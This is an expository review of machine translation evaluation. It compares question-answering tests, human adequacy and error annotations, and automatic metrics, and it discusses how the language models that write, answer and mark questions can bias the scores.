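In the Portuguese study, the senders' usability ratings followed the question score more closely than they followed the validators' rating of the same translations. Question tests and ratings can disagree because they are sensitive to different errors. The table shows seven flawed translations of the medicine label, which should read "Take 10 milligrams every 12 hours for 5 days, without alcohol." It assumes that the question writer sees only the source text, while the raters see both the source and the translation.

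| Error | Example | Question score | Adequacy score or error annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed negation | "with alcohol" | Falls if a question covers alcohol | Should fall sharply, but automatic metrics may barely react |
| Wrong number | "100 milligrams" | Falls if a question covers the dose and the marker can tell the numbers apart | Falls only if the annotator checks the digits |
| Omitted detail | No mention of alcohol | Falls if a question covers alcohol | Falls if the annotator compares the texts closely, since the English reads well |
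| Inconsistent name | "paracetamol" in one paragraph, "acetaminophen" in another | Usually unchanged | Usually unchanged if annotators score each segment separately |
| Added content | "with food" | Usually unchanged | Falls if the annotator notices and counts additions |
| Wrong tone | "Pop 10 milligrams" | Unchanged | Falls if the scheme covers style |
| Clumsy grammar | "Take you 10 milligrams" | Unchanged if the reader still understands | Falls if the scheme covers fluency |

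Tone and grammar often don't affect how much of the meaning survives, so a strict adequacy score would leave them out, whereas MQM and ESA scores include them.

### Changed facts

A reader of both texts would probably notice a reversed negation. Automatic metrics are less dependable because the reversed sentence contains almost the same words. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) describes tests on Indian languages in which researchers planted errors such as negated verbs. Negation strongly affected scores in Tamil and Telugu, while scores in the other languages stayed stable.

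For this reason, *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) did not rely on COMET or CometKiwi to check negation. It used GPT-5.6-Terra to label the main clause of each translation as affirmative or negated, and compared the label with the source. This amounts to asking one question per sentence. The translation models mostly preserved negation, though slightly less well than affirmative statements.

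Numbers are harder to judge, because a changed number isn't always a mistake. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists errors in translated exam questions. In one Danish maths problem, Tim lives 3 km from school instead of 2 miles. Two miles is about 3.2 km, so the conversion would be sensible in a story, but it changes the arithmetic in a maths problem. The translation would probably lose a mark on a question about the distance in both cases, while an annotator could accept the conversion in the story and penalise it in the maths problem.

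Learned metrics also miss some types of error. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) reports that every metric it tested scored a sound translation above an unrelated one and above the same words in random order. But the metrics were weak at detecting wrong tenses, substituted titles and ancient words translated in their modern sense, and none was reliable for every type of error. A question such as "Has the general already left?" could catch a wrong tense, but only if the question writer thought to ask it.

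### Wording and understanding

Clumsy wording can lower a translation's rating even if readers understand it. Similarly, readers of the German texts seemed to learn more from Systran than from Moses, although Moses had the higher BLEU score. In *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging*, Ayvazyan, Hao and Pym (2026) had ChatGPT translate Australian government instructions for surviving an earthquake into Chinese and Spanish. Native-speaking students then answered multiple-choice questions using only the translations. The Chinese translation's verb for taking cover usually refers to covering fire in battle. An annotator would probably mark it as an error, but 94% of the readers understood that they should find something to shelter them.

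Other questions revealed problems that an annotator might overlook. The English tells drivers who have stopped to "proceed cautiously" after the earthquake. The Spanish, "continúa con precaución", is almost literal, yet only 25% of readers understood that they should drive on. Most thought they should simply stay cautious. The Spanish instruction about doorways uses "puerta", which usually means a door. An annotator might call this a minor error because the sentence later mentions load-bearing support, but only 44% of readers understood that the instruction was about sheltering under a door frame.

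Nobody answered the same questions from the English text, so the original may have caused some of the misreadings. "Proceed cautiously" isn't especially clear in English either. The researchers also chose phrases they already suspected were faulty. A question writer who saw only the source text might not have asked about any of them.

### Stitched documents in Korean

When annotators score each sentence or paragraph separately, they can't easily record an inconsistency between two sentences. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, tested this with 23 English documents from WMT's 2025 contest, which nine systems and a human translator had translated into Korean. Ten professional translators used ESA to annotate separate segments, whole documents by one translator or system, and stitched documents, in which each segment came from a randomly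 chosen translator or system. The annotators did not know that some documents were stitched.

The verb at the end of a Korean sentence shows how politely the speaker is addressing the listener. One stitched social media post goes from plain to formal-polite to informal-polite in three sentences, with no such change in the English. Yet stitched documents scored 86.93 out of 100 on average, and coherent ones 86.11. The difference is well within the 3 points that Kim and colleagues had chosen as the limit for calling the two equivalent. Annotators also marked about the same number of errors per segment, 2.37 in stitched documents and 2.31 in coherent ones. The study has 18,420 annotations, a third for each form.

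The guidelines, which included Korean examples, required annotators to mark each inconsistency in terminology or speech level and to lower the segment's score.

In a separate check, three researchers compared 102 pairs of passages, one coherent and one stitched in each pair, without knowing which was which. When asked which passage read as the work of a single translator, they picked the coherent one in 87.3% of the pairs, so the inconsistency was easy to see for someone looking for it.

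A document's ESA score is the average of its segment scores. A formal-polite sentence is good Korean on its own, and is at fault only because it doesn't match the sentences around it. The annotator has to choose a sentence to penalise, and the form has no place to record that the document as a whole is inconsistent. Kim and colleagues conclude that annotators notice the inconsistency but the protocol doesn't capture it.

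That conclusion may be slightly too strong. The researchers in the check saw two versions side by side and answered a direct question about consistency, while the annotators saw one version at a time and had other errors to look for. Some annotators may not have noticed the shifts. Asking them about consistency right after they scored a document would help show whether they had. The result also applies only to ESA and English-to-Korean translation. MQM with explicit categories for errors between sentences might do better.

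All 14 automatic metrics also gave the two kinds of document equivalent scores. This is unsurprising for six of them, because they score each segment separately and stitching does not change the segments. The other eight use more context, although the whole-document version of xCOMET can process only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), which leaves out most of a long document. The most striking failure is FALCON, which has GPT-4.1 judge the full document on nine criteria about how the text holds together, yet its average scores differed by only 0.04 points.

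Kim and colleagues did not run a question test, so nobody knows how one would have scored these documents. Ordinary questions about content would probably miss the inconsistency too. For example, one sentence in the social media post says that somebody waved, and the answer to "What did the person do?" is the same at every level of politeness.

Question scores can also miss factual inconsistencies. In a Danish exam question from *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, the size of a piece of land is first given correctly as 200 acres and later as 200 hectares, which is about two and a half times as large. Someone asked for the size could answer from the first mention and get full marks.

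Catching these problems takes questions that connect several parts of the text:

- For a changed name, the evaluator can ask for the name separately in each paragraph and compare the answers with one another. Asking how many different drugs a leaflet mentions could also work, although a model that knows paracetamol and acetaminophen are the same drug would correctly answer "one" and miss the problem.
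- For a changed measurement, the evaluator can ask for the land's size wherever the text mentions it.
- For a changed speech level, the evaluator can ask whether the narrator addresses the reader equally politely throughout. The English text can't supply the correct answer, because it doesn't mark politeness in this way, so the question writer has to decide that the narrator should be consistent.

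### Readable translations that lose content

Omissions in a fluent translation are a different problem, because a reader has to compare it closely with the source to notice them. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, tested 306 English speakers on this. The participants believed that a system called TransLingo had translated an English text into Chinese and back, but the researchers had prepared the English output in advance. Participants saw the output beside the original and rated its overall quality relative to the original from 1 to 7.

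The study varied both the source text and the output. The source was either a simple story written by ChatGPT or a passage from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations* with sentences averaging 72 words. The readable output was a ChatGPT paraphrase that prioritised easy reading. For the faithful output, a researcher restored content that the paraphrase had simplified or omitted. Each participant rated two texts of one kind.

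The table shows the results. Word overlap is the number of distinct content words that appear in both the output and the source, divided by the number that appear in either.

| Source text | Version | Word overlap | COMET | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple stories | Readable | 0.377 | 0.869 | 5.27 |
| Simple stories | Faithful | 0.713 | 0.914 | 5.85 |
| *Meditations* | Readable | 0.138 | 0.670 | 5.21 |
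| *Meditations* | Faithful | 0.452 | 0.753 | 5.23 |

Participants rated the faithful version of the simple stories 0.58 points higher than the readable version. For the *Meditations*, the difference was 0.02, although the original was on the screen and the readable version shared only 14% of the content words. COMET scored the faithful version higher in both cases. So readers seemed to notice the lost content only when the source was easy.

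This evidence is limited because there were only two texts of each kind, and they differed in genre and age as well as difficulty. For the *Meditations*, the data are compatible with a difference of up to 0.4 points in either direction. Word overlap also exaggerates the loss, because it counts a good synonym as a missing word. Mao and colleagues tested the readable and faithful versions in different periods between August 2023 and February 2025, so participants' expectations of AI may have changed in between. A general change would not explain why the gap between the versions depended on the source, but it could have made both gaps larger or smaller.

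COMET's success here may not extend to smaller omissions. *M²PO* (2025), a paper on training translation models, tested metrics on HalOmi, a collection of translations with omissions and invented content. When the test included partial omissions, performance fell by 11.6 points for a large version of CometKiwi and by 10.8 for xCOMET.

In a question test, if the readable version drops one of Aurelius's points and a question covers it, the answerer can't find the answer and the score falls. The answerer doesn't need to be able to follow the original, because the question writer has already done the difficult reading. With human answerers, though, the readable version may have an advantage on the points it keeps, because a reader may miss an answer in a 72-word sentence and find it easily in a short one. The score then measures what readers understood, and a faithful translation could lose to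 one that says less. A model is less likely to struggle with long sentences, so its answers should reflect more closely what the text contains.

### Content that exists only in the translation

Additions are the main blind spot of questions written from the source. Suppose a translation of the label reads "Take 10 milligrams with food every 12 hours for 5 days, without alcohol." The test then runs as follows:

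1. The question writer reads the source text and writes questions that it answers. They concern the dose, the interval, the duration and alcohol.
2. The source text supplies the correct answers, and none of them involves food.
3. The answerer looks in the translation for the answers to those four questions. They are all there, and "with food" doesn't change any of them.
4. All four answers match, and the question score is 1.

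Asking more questions based on the source would not help, because nothing in the source would lead to a question about food. The addition might still appear in the answer to a broad question such as "How should the patient take the medicine?", but AskQE's nearly identical scores for harmful and harmless additions suggest that this doesn't happen reliably.

Writing questions with the candidate translations in view is only a partial remedy. In TREQA, Fernandes and colleagues require every answer to come from the original passage. If a candidate adds "with food" to an instruction to take a medicine, the question "What should the medicine be taken with?" isn't allowed, because the answer isn't in the original.

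The solution, which Krubiński and colleagues tried in MTEQA, is to write questions from the translation as well. "What should the patient take the medicine with?" gets "food" from the translation and "not stated" from the source, so the addition costs a mark. The answerer must be free to say "not stated". With one question for each fact, the two scores for the label would be:

| Translation | Questions from the source | Questions from the translation |
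|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Wrong dose | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Alcohol warning omitted | 3 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| "With food" added | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 |

Reporting the two scores separately shows what kind of error the translation has. Adding them, as one version of MTEQA does, loses this information. The translation with the omission would get 0.75 + 1 = 1.75 and the one with the addition would get 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, so opposite errors would get almost the same total.

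Questions based on the translation also penalise harmless clarifications. If a translator writes "medical examination" where the source has only "examination", the question "What kind of examination?" has no answer in the source, and the translation loses a mark. Annotators can accept such clarifications. *MAATS* (2025) describes a translation system in which language models act as MQM-style annotators. Its instructions define an addition as extra words that are not in the source and do not improve the meaning, so a helpful clarification isn't an error.

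Ratings can miss additions too. The label with the added food still conveys all of the source's meaning, so an annotator who took the direct assessment instructions literally could give it 100.

### What fiction readers notice

Some differences between translations have little to do with content. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"*, 15 keen readers compared published English translations of 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels with machine translations by AI agents. They read two versions of an 8,000-word excerpt, then compared them side by side in passages of about 300 words. They chose the human version in 522 of the 772 side-by-side comparisons (68%). After reading the whole excerpts, they preferred the human version in 19 of 30 cases, which could be chance, and they couldn't reliably tell which version was the machine's.

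One of the Polish novels describes a man whose body is failing. In the machine version, "his legs refuse obedience and his eyes no longer come together in seeing". In the human version, the legs "won't do what they're told to" and the eyes "can't make out the world". If asked what is wrong with the man, a reader of either version would say that he can't control his legs or see properly. Both translations would get full marks, although one reader found the human version much easier and more natural to read.

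Strict adequacy ratings might not separate the two versions either, since both convey the facts. The readers never saw the originals, so they judged only the English. Automatic scores were higher for the machine translations, including LiTransProQA's, which were 0.996 for the machine translations and 0.920 for the human ones. The LiTransProQA result is partly circular, because the agents had used a modified version of it to review and revise their own translations.

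Content questions could still detect some of the problems behind the readers' preference for human translations. Readers most often chose the human version of a passage for its smoothness (92 of 522 comments), and they cited natural wording in 80 comments. But in 64 comments, they said the human version made it easier to follow what was happening. One reader found it "difficult to determine who was speaking" in a machine translation. Another complained that it was never clear in the machine version of a scene what was impressive about a cook, while in the human version it was clearly her physique. Asking who speaks a line, or what is impressive about the cook, would expose both problems.

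## Errors made by the language models that ask, answer and mark

A question about who speaks a line exposes a confusing translation only if the model answering it is confused where a human reader would be. A strong language model may work out the speaker from the rest of the scene, so the translation scores higher than it should. Models also make mistakes when they write questions and mark answers, and these mistakes can raise or lower a translation's score.

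Most of the direct evidence comes from AskQE and TREQA, which used models from 2024. No one seems to have published a rerun of either system with 2026 models, so the evidence on newer models comes mainly from related tasks, such as reading translated articles and marking translation errors.

### Questions that miss the error or repeat it

Fernandes and colleagues read through cases in which TREQA, running on Qwen2.5 72B, got the ranking wrong. Some errors came from question generation, and others from answers that paraphrased the text or inferred something from it. In other cases the expert's preference was unclear, so no metric could be expected to match it. They give examples of each kind but no counts.

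Some questions did not cover the error, so the faulty translation's score was too high. Others were about a detail that both candidate translations got wrong, which lowered both scores without helping to distinguish the translations.

A few questions had a candidate's error in their wording. For example, a question writer that has seen the overdose translation of the medicine label might ask, "How often should the patient take the 100 milligrams?" The answerer copies "every 12 hours" from that translation. The reference gives 10 milligrams, but the answerer will probably ignore the mismatch and copy "every 12 hours" from it too. The answers agree because the wrong dose is in the question and not in an answer, so the translation keeps the mark. A stricter answerer would reply that the reference mentions no such dose, and the translation would lose the mark. TREQA's answerer will usually copy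 something, because its instructions tell it to copy a phrase and don't offer "not stated" as a reply.

The same weakness appeared earlier in programs that check news summaries with questions written from the summary itself. *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* (Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett, 2022) describes a summary that correctly said somebody collected matchbox labels but included an invented detail, that the collecting had gone on for 15 years. The question about the labels came out as "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" The article doesn't contain the answer, so the program would reject the correct detail about the labels. In one dataset, 93% of the questions that the program QAFactEval wrote about faulty summaries repeated some invented material. In another, QAFactEval accepted 93% of the correct details when the question contained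 no invented material, but only 65% when it did.

Shorter questions repeat fewer errors, but they can be too vague. "Where was there heavy rain?" has one answer in a summary that mentions only Cambridgeshire. The article also reports heavy rain in Norfolk and Lincolnshire, so the answerer may name those instead, and the correct detail fails the check again. Kamoi and colleagues had people write 2,186 questions of different lengths for 150 summaries, and no single length did better than the automatically written questions. Results improved only when the researchers used the human labels to pick the best question for each detail afterwards. They conclude that better models won't fix the problem, because nobody knows in advance which parts of the summary are false.

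That argument applies to any question written from a text that may contain errors, including a candidate translation. It doesn't apply to AskQE, which writes its questions from the source alone. A sensible remedy for candidate-aware questions would be to drop any that assume something the reference doesn't support. *Beyond BLEU* has a similar check, and its human judge found that 98.5% of 200 questions that passed assumed only what the reference states. But the model had written those questions from the reference, so the check had few bad questions to remove. TREQA has no such filter, and the effect of adding one for candidate-aware questions is untested.

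### When the first translation supplies the answer key

In candidate-aware question writing, the question writer may also copy its answers from a candidate. TREQA's writer often copied from the first candidate in the list, especially when there was no reference, so TREQA discards the writer's answers. In one experiment, Fernandes and colleagues kept these answers and changed the order of the candidates. Accuracy rose sharply when the better translation came first and fell below chance when the worse one did.

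The medicine label shows why. The table gives the marks for the question about the dose.

| Source of the correct answer | Listed first | Correct answer, according to the test | Overdose translation | Correct translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question writer | Overdose translation | 100 milligrams | 1 | 0 |
| Question writer | Correct translation | 10 milligrams | 0 | 1 |
| Answerer, reading the reference | Either | 10 milligrams | 0 | 1 |

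When the test uses the question writer's answers, the translation listed first wins. A researcher who always happened to list the better translation first would report excellent accuracy, even though the test measured only the order.

Having the answerer produce the correct answer afresh reduced the bias. This is one of the better-tested remedies, because Fernandes and colleagues ran the same comparison with and without it. It can't remove the bias completely, since the first candidate can still influence which questions the writer asks and how it words them. Running the test in both orders and averaging the scores should cancel much of the remaining bias, but it requires writing the questions twice.

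### An answerer that understands too much

A model that knows a drug's usual dose may answer with that dose instead of the wrong one in the translation. *Beyond BLEU* drops questions that a model can answer without any text, but this wouldn't prevent the error. The question would be kept because the model can't guess the dose without the passage, but it can guess once it reads the drug's name there.

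Models can also work out what a garbled passage means without specialist knowledge. If the translation reads "Take 10 milligrams every 12 for 5 days", a model asked how often to take the drug will almost certainly answer "every 12 hours". Some patients would make the same guess, but others would be unsure.

The human check in *Beyond BLEU* gives some evidence that models silently repair damaged text as they read it. The model chose an answer four times where the human judge found none in a real system translation, but the two agreed on all 50 questions when they read the intact references. Fifty questions is a small sample, and the judge may have been too strict. But the model was more lenient than the judge only when the text was damaged, as we would expect if it were repairing errors.

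Models also cope better than people with text that is intact but hard to read. In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models for Estimating the Reading Comprehension Question Difficulty* (2025), OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o beat human participants on several parts of a reading test. In *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication* (2025), a model simulated patients rating how hard hospital discharge summaries were to understand. For one long summary, 30% of the real participants chose "somewhat difficult" or "extremely difficult", but the model never did. A model's score on questions about a leaflet is therefore likely to overstate how well patients will understand it.

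One remedy is to make the answerer copy its answer word for word, so that it doesn't turn "100 milligrams" into "10 milligrams". TREQA does this for English passages, yet Fernandes and colleagues still found answers that the passage didn't support. A program could check whether each answer appears in the translation. This would catch a changed dose, but it wouldn't help with multiple-choice questions or with English answers about a foreign text. Almaghout and colleagues did a similar check when they asked four models to mark translation errors and give the position of each one. At least 80% of the positions did not match the words that the model had quoted, so the researchers searched the text for those words.

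Another remedy is to use a weaker model as the reader. In *JRE-L* (2025), which describes a system for writing science journalism, language models rated two articles as about equally readable, although a human reader found one of them more accessible. A smaller model then read the articles and took notes, and it took better notes from the article that explained its subject in plainer language.

The benefit of using a weak model as the reader is unproven in translation tests. TREQA ranked translations about as well with a small question-answering model as with a large one, but that doesn't show that the small model makes the mistakes a person would make. Testing this would require people and models to answer the same questions from the same faulty translations, as the *Beyond BLEU* judge did on a small scale.

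### Professional translations that lose a sixth of their marks

The opposite problem, in which a good translation looks bad, arises when the answerer has to read a language that it knows less well. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (Da Silva and Eicher, 2026) measured this with 150 articles in up to 18 languages. Five models, each from a different company or laboratory, answered the same questions about each article, always in English, while only the language of the article changed. Because professional human translators had translated the articles, this was in effect a question test of good translations.

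On the harder open questions, the models' average word-overlap F1 was 0.456 when they read English. It was 0.078 lower for the other languages, a loss of about 17%. The loss tended to be larger for languages with fewer digital resources, although Swahili lost less than Portuguese. The loss was also slightly larger for articles published after a model's training data ended. If it came from the models having memorized the English articles, it should have been smaller for new ones.

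A test that evaluates translations by question answering could lose more than 17%. The gaps were largest for questions about stated facts and questions that combine facts from different places, which are the kinds such tests mostly ask. Questions written by people also gave a larger gap (0.152) than those generated for the study.

Part of the gap may come from wording rather than poor reading. The correct answers were in English, so a model that has just read the English article can reuse its wording, which raises F1, while a model that has read the Portuguese version has to choose its own English words. But when people compared pairs of answers without knowing which language each came from, they preferred the answer from the better-resourced language in 61.6% of the cases where they had a preference, so at least some of the gap seems to come from worse answers.

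In tests by Fernandes and colleagues, the relative loss was larger for Qwen2.5, at 22% to 30% for German, Russian and Chinese, which are all well-resourced languages. Newer models may therefore read foreign text better, but the comparison is loose because the two studies used different questions and languages.

The loss matters less when comparing two systems that translate into the same language, because both lose marks for it. But it makes comparisons between languages unfair, since a system that scores 0.75 into Portuguese and 0.65 into Fon may be equally good in both. Using a professional translation as a control, as in the older human reading tests, would work here too, but it costs money and the test is meant to work without a reference. Backtranslation, which Ki and colleagues chose for AskQE, avoids the loss because the model reads only English, but it can hide errors.

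### Marks on which people and models disagree

In early tests of TREQA, a general-purpose language model gave 4 out of 5 to a great many of the answers it marked. Marking like this pushes scores towards the middle. If the correct answer is "10 mg" and the marker gives 4 to both "10 mg" and "100 milligrams", the correct translation scores too low, the overdose scores too high, and the question no longer separates them. Fernandes and colleagues mention the resulting ties only in a footnote and give no figures. A simpler instruction, such as asking whether the two answers would lead a reader to do the same thing, might have worked better, and newer models may spread their marks more widely. Neither idea has been tested on TREQA.

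Human markers aren't a dependable standard either. In da Silva and Eicher's study, people rated how adequate the models' answers were, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was below 0.154. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and researchers usually want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. The same study got a clearer result by asking people which of two answers was better. A question test could likewise have the marker compare the answers from two candidate translations, but it would then rank the translations without scoring them.

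Marking errors in a whole translation is harder than comparing two short answers, and disagreement over which errors to mark is well documented. Almaghout and colleagues compared professional annotators with Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B on translations from a 2023 contest, using the MQM scheme. The table gives the F1 score for how well two sets of marked errors match, where 1 means both contain the same errors.

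| Errors compared | Two people | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 0.51 | 0.39 to 0.44 |
| Major errors | 0.45 | 0.31 to 0.43 |
| Minor errors | 0.33 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| Mistranslations | 0.37 | 0.32 to 0.37 |
| Omissions | 0.36 | 0.06 to 0.30 |
| Additions | 0.26 | 0.11 to 0.21 |

Two professionals reading the same translation agreed on about half of the errors. Models agreed with the professionals nearly as often on mistranslations but much less on minor errors, and most models also agreed much less on omissions. Almaghout and colleagues say models struggle to identify minor errors. In *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026), however, models were stricter than the human annotators and often more sensitive to subtle errors. Both could be true, since a model that notices many small flaws that people let pass will also agree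 poorly with those people. Human agreement on minor errors was 0.33, so the annotations can't be used to decide whether the models or the people are right.

Two current models can also disagree with each other. In *AfriScience-MT* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite judged translations of scientific documents into and out of six African languages. Their fluency ratings correlated at 0.84, but their counts of accuracy errors correlated at only 0.12. Gemini reported 4.71 errors on average and GPT-5.5 reported 0.71, so a pass mark that suits one would be useless with the other. The researchers averaged the two models' results, but the average mostly follows the model that reports more errors.

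Results were better in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), where Gemini 3 Flash and native speakers rated the same translations. Their ratings had a correlation above 0.86 for French and Indonesian and at least 0.73 for Khmer, Javanese and Ukrainian. The researchers compare this with 0.48, a typical correlation between two people using ESA. However, that figure comes from other translations, and high correlations are easier to reach when a set mixes very good and very bad translations. The safest practice is to have people mark a sample of the answers in each new language and subject. Almaghout and colleagues recommend a similar check for models that mark translation errors, because agreement varied so much between languages.

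### Runs that differ without any randomness

A developer who runs a question test twice may get two different results, even with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the token (a word or piece of a word) with the highest score. This choice is not random, but computers round after each addition when they calculate the scores, so the order of the additions can change a score. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1000 if the computer adds from left to right, because each 4 is lost in the rounding. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1010.

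Servers process requests in batches, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the order of the additions depends on the batch. The order can make a tiny difference to the result. This usually changes nothing, but when two tokens have almost the same score, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ too. The calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, but users can't control whose requests share a batch with theirs.

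*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B was given one fixed prompt, alone and in batches of identical copies. In a batch of eight, the output differed from that of the prompt run alone, starting at the 58th token. In batches of 32 and 128, it did not differ. One prompt can't show how often this happens. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy on the same set of tasks varied by double-digit percentages between such runs.

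Question writing is the step most likely to vary between runs, because the output is long and there are many reasonable questions to ask. Fernandes and colleagues found that greedy decoding produced different text on different computer set-ups, and fixed the software version to keep TREQA stable. In *Beyond BLEU*, 99.96% of the answering calls returned identical text in two runs, as did about 98% of the calls that wrote wrong options. Only 58% to 63% of the question-writing calls did, mostly because one of the two question-writing passes used random sampling on purpose to find more questions.

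The effect on a system's average was small in *Beyond BLEU*, which has thousands of questions, but it can be large for a single text. With eight questions about a paragraph, a question that appears in only one of two runs can change the score by about 0.12.

When Fernandes and colleagues ran each Qwen model five times with random sampling, one run reached nearly 70% on LITERARY, about 5 points above the best greedy result in their main comparison. TREQA led COMET by less than 3 points in that comparison, so random variation between runs can matter more than the choice of metric. Nobody can tell in advance which run will be best, and the experiment doesn't show whether pooling the questions from all five runs would beat a typical single run.

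Higher numerical precision can reduce the unintended differences. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that variation in greedy decoding across 12 combinations of graphics processor, number of processors and batch size almost vanished with 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. However, 32-bit numbers double the memory the model needs, and customers of a hosted model usually can't choose them. If the questions in a question test don't depend on the candidates, a less demanding remedy is to write them once, publish them and reuse them for every system.

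### One model in all three roles

AskQE uses one model to write and answer the questions, and *Beyond BLEU* uses one model for everything. A model that misreads a text once is likely to misread it again. In the invented story about Ana and her brother, a model that wrongly takes "Llegó tarde" to mean that Ana arrived late might translate it as "She arrived late". If the same model then uses the Spanish to write the reference answer to "Who arrived late?", it will answer "Ana". The answer from the translation is also "Ana", so the mistranslation gets full marks. The filters don't help, because the same model runs them.

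This can happen even when the translator and the answerer are different models, because models trained on similar text can share biases. Almaghout and colleagues found an example in translations from English into Egyptian Arabic. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety, instead of Egyptian. Human annotators consistently followed the guidelines and gave these translations zero, with an alpha above 0.90. All four models had the same instruction but gave them high scores, which the researchers attributed to a bias towards the variety that is more common in training data. A question test would also miss the use of the wrong variety, because a model can answer questions about the content equally well in either one.

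Shared misreadings seem to be rare when the text is simple and everything is in one language. The judge in *Beyond BLEU* found the answer key correct for 99.5% of 200 questions, most of them about short sentences. Such misreadings are probably more common in fiction, and in tests where the model has to get the correct answers from a foreign source text.

The obvious remedy is to use models from different developers to ask, answer and mark the questions, and to send a question to a person when two answerers disagree about the source text. TREQA's comparison of a large and a small answerer doesn't test whether using different developers' models helps, because both were Qwen models. A fair test would use translations with known errors, have the model that translated the text answer the questions in one run and an unrelated model answer them in another, and count the errors each run missed.
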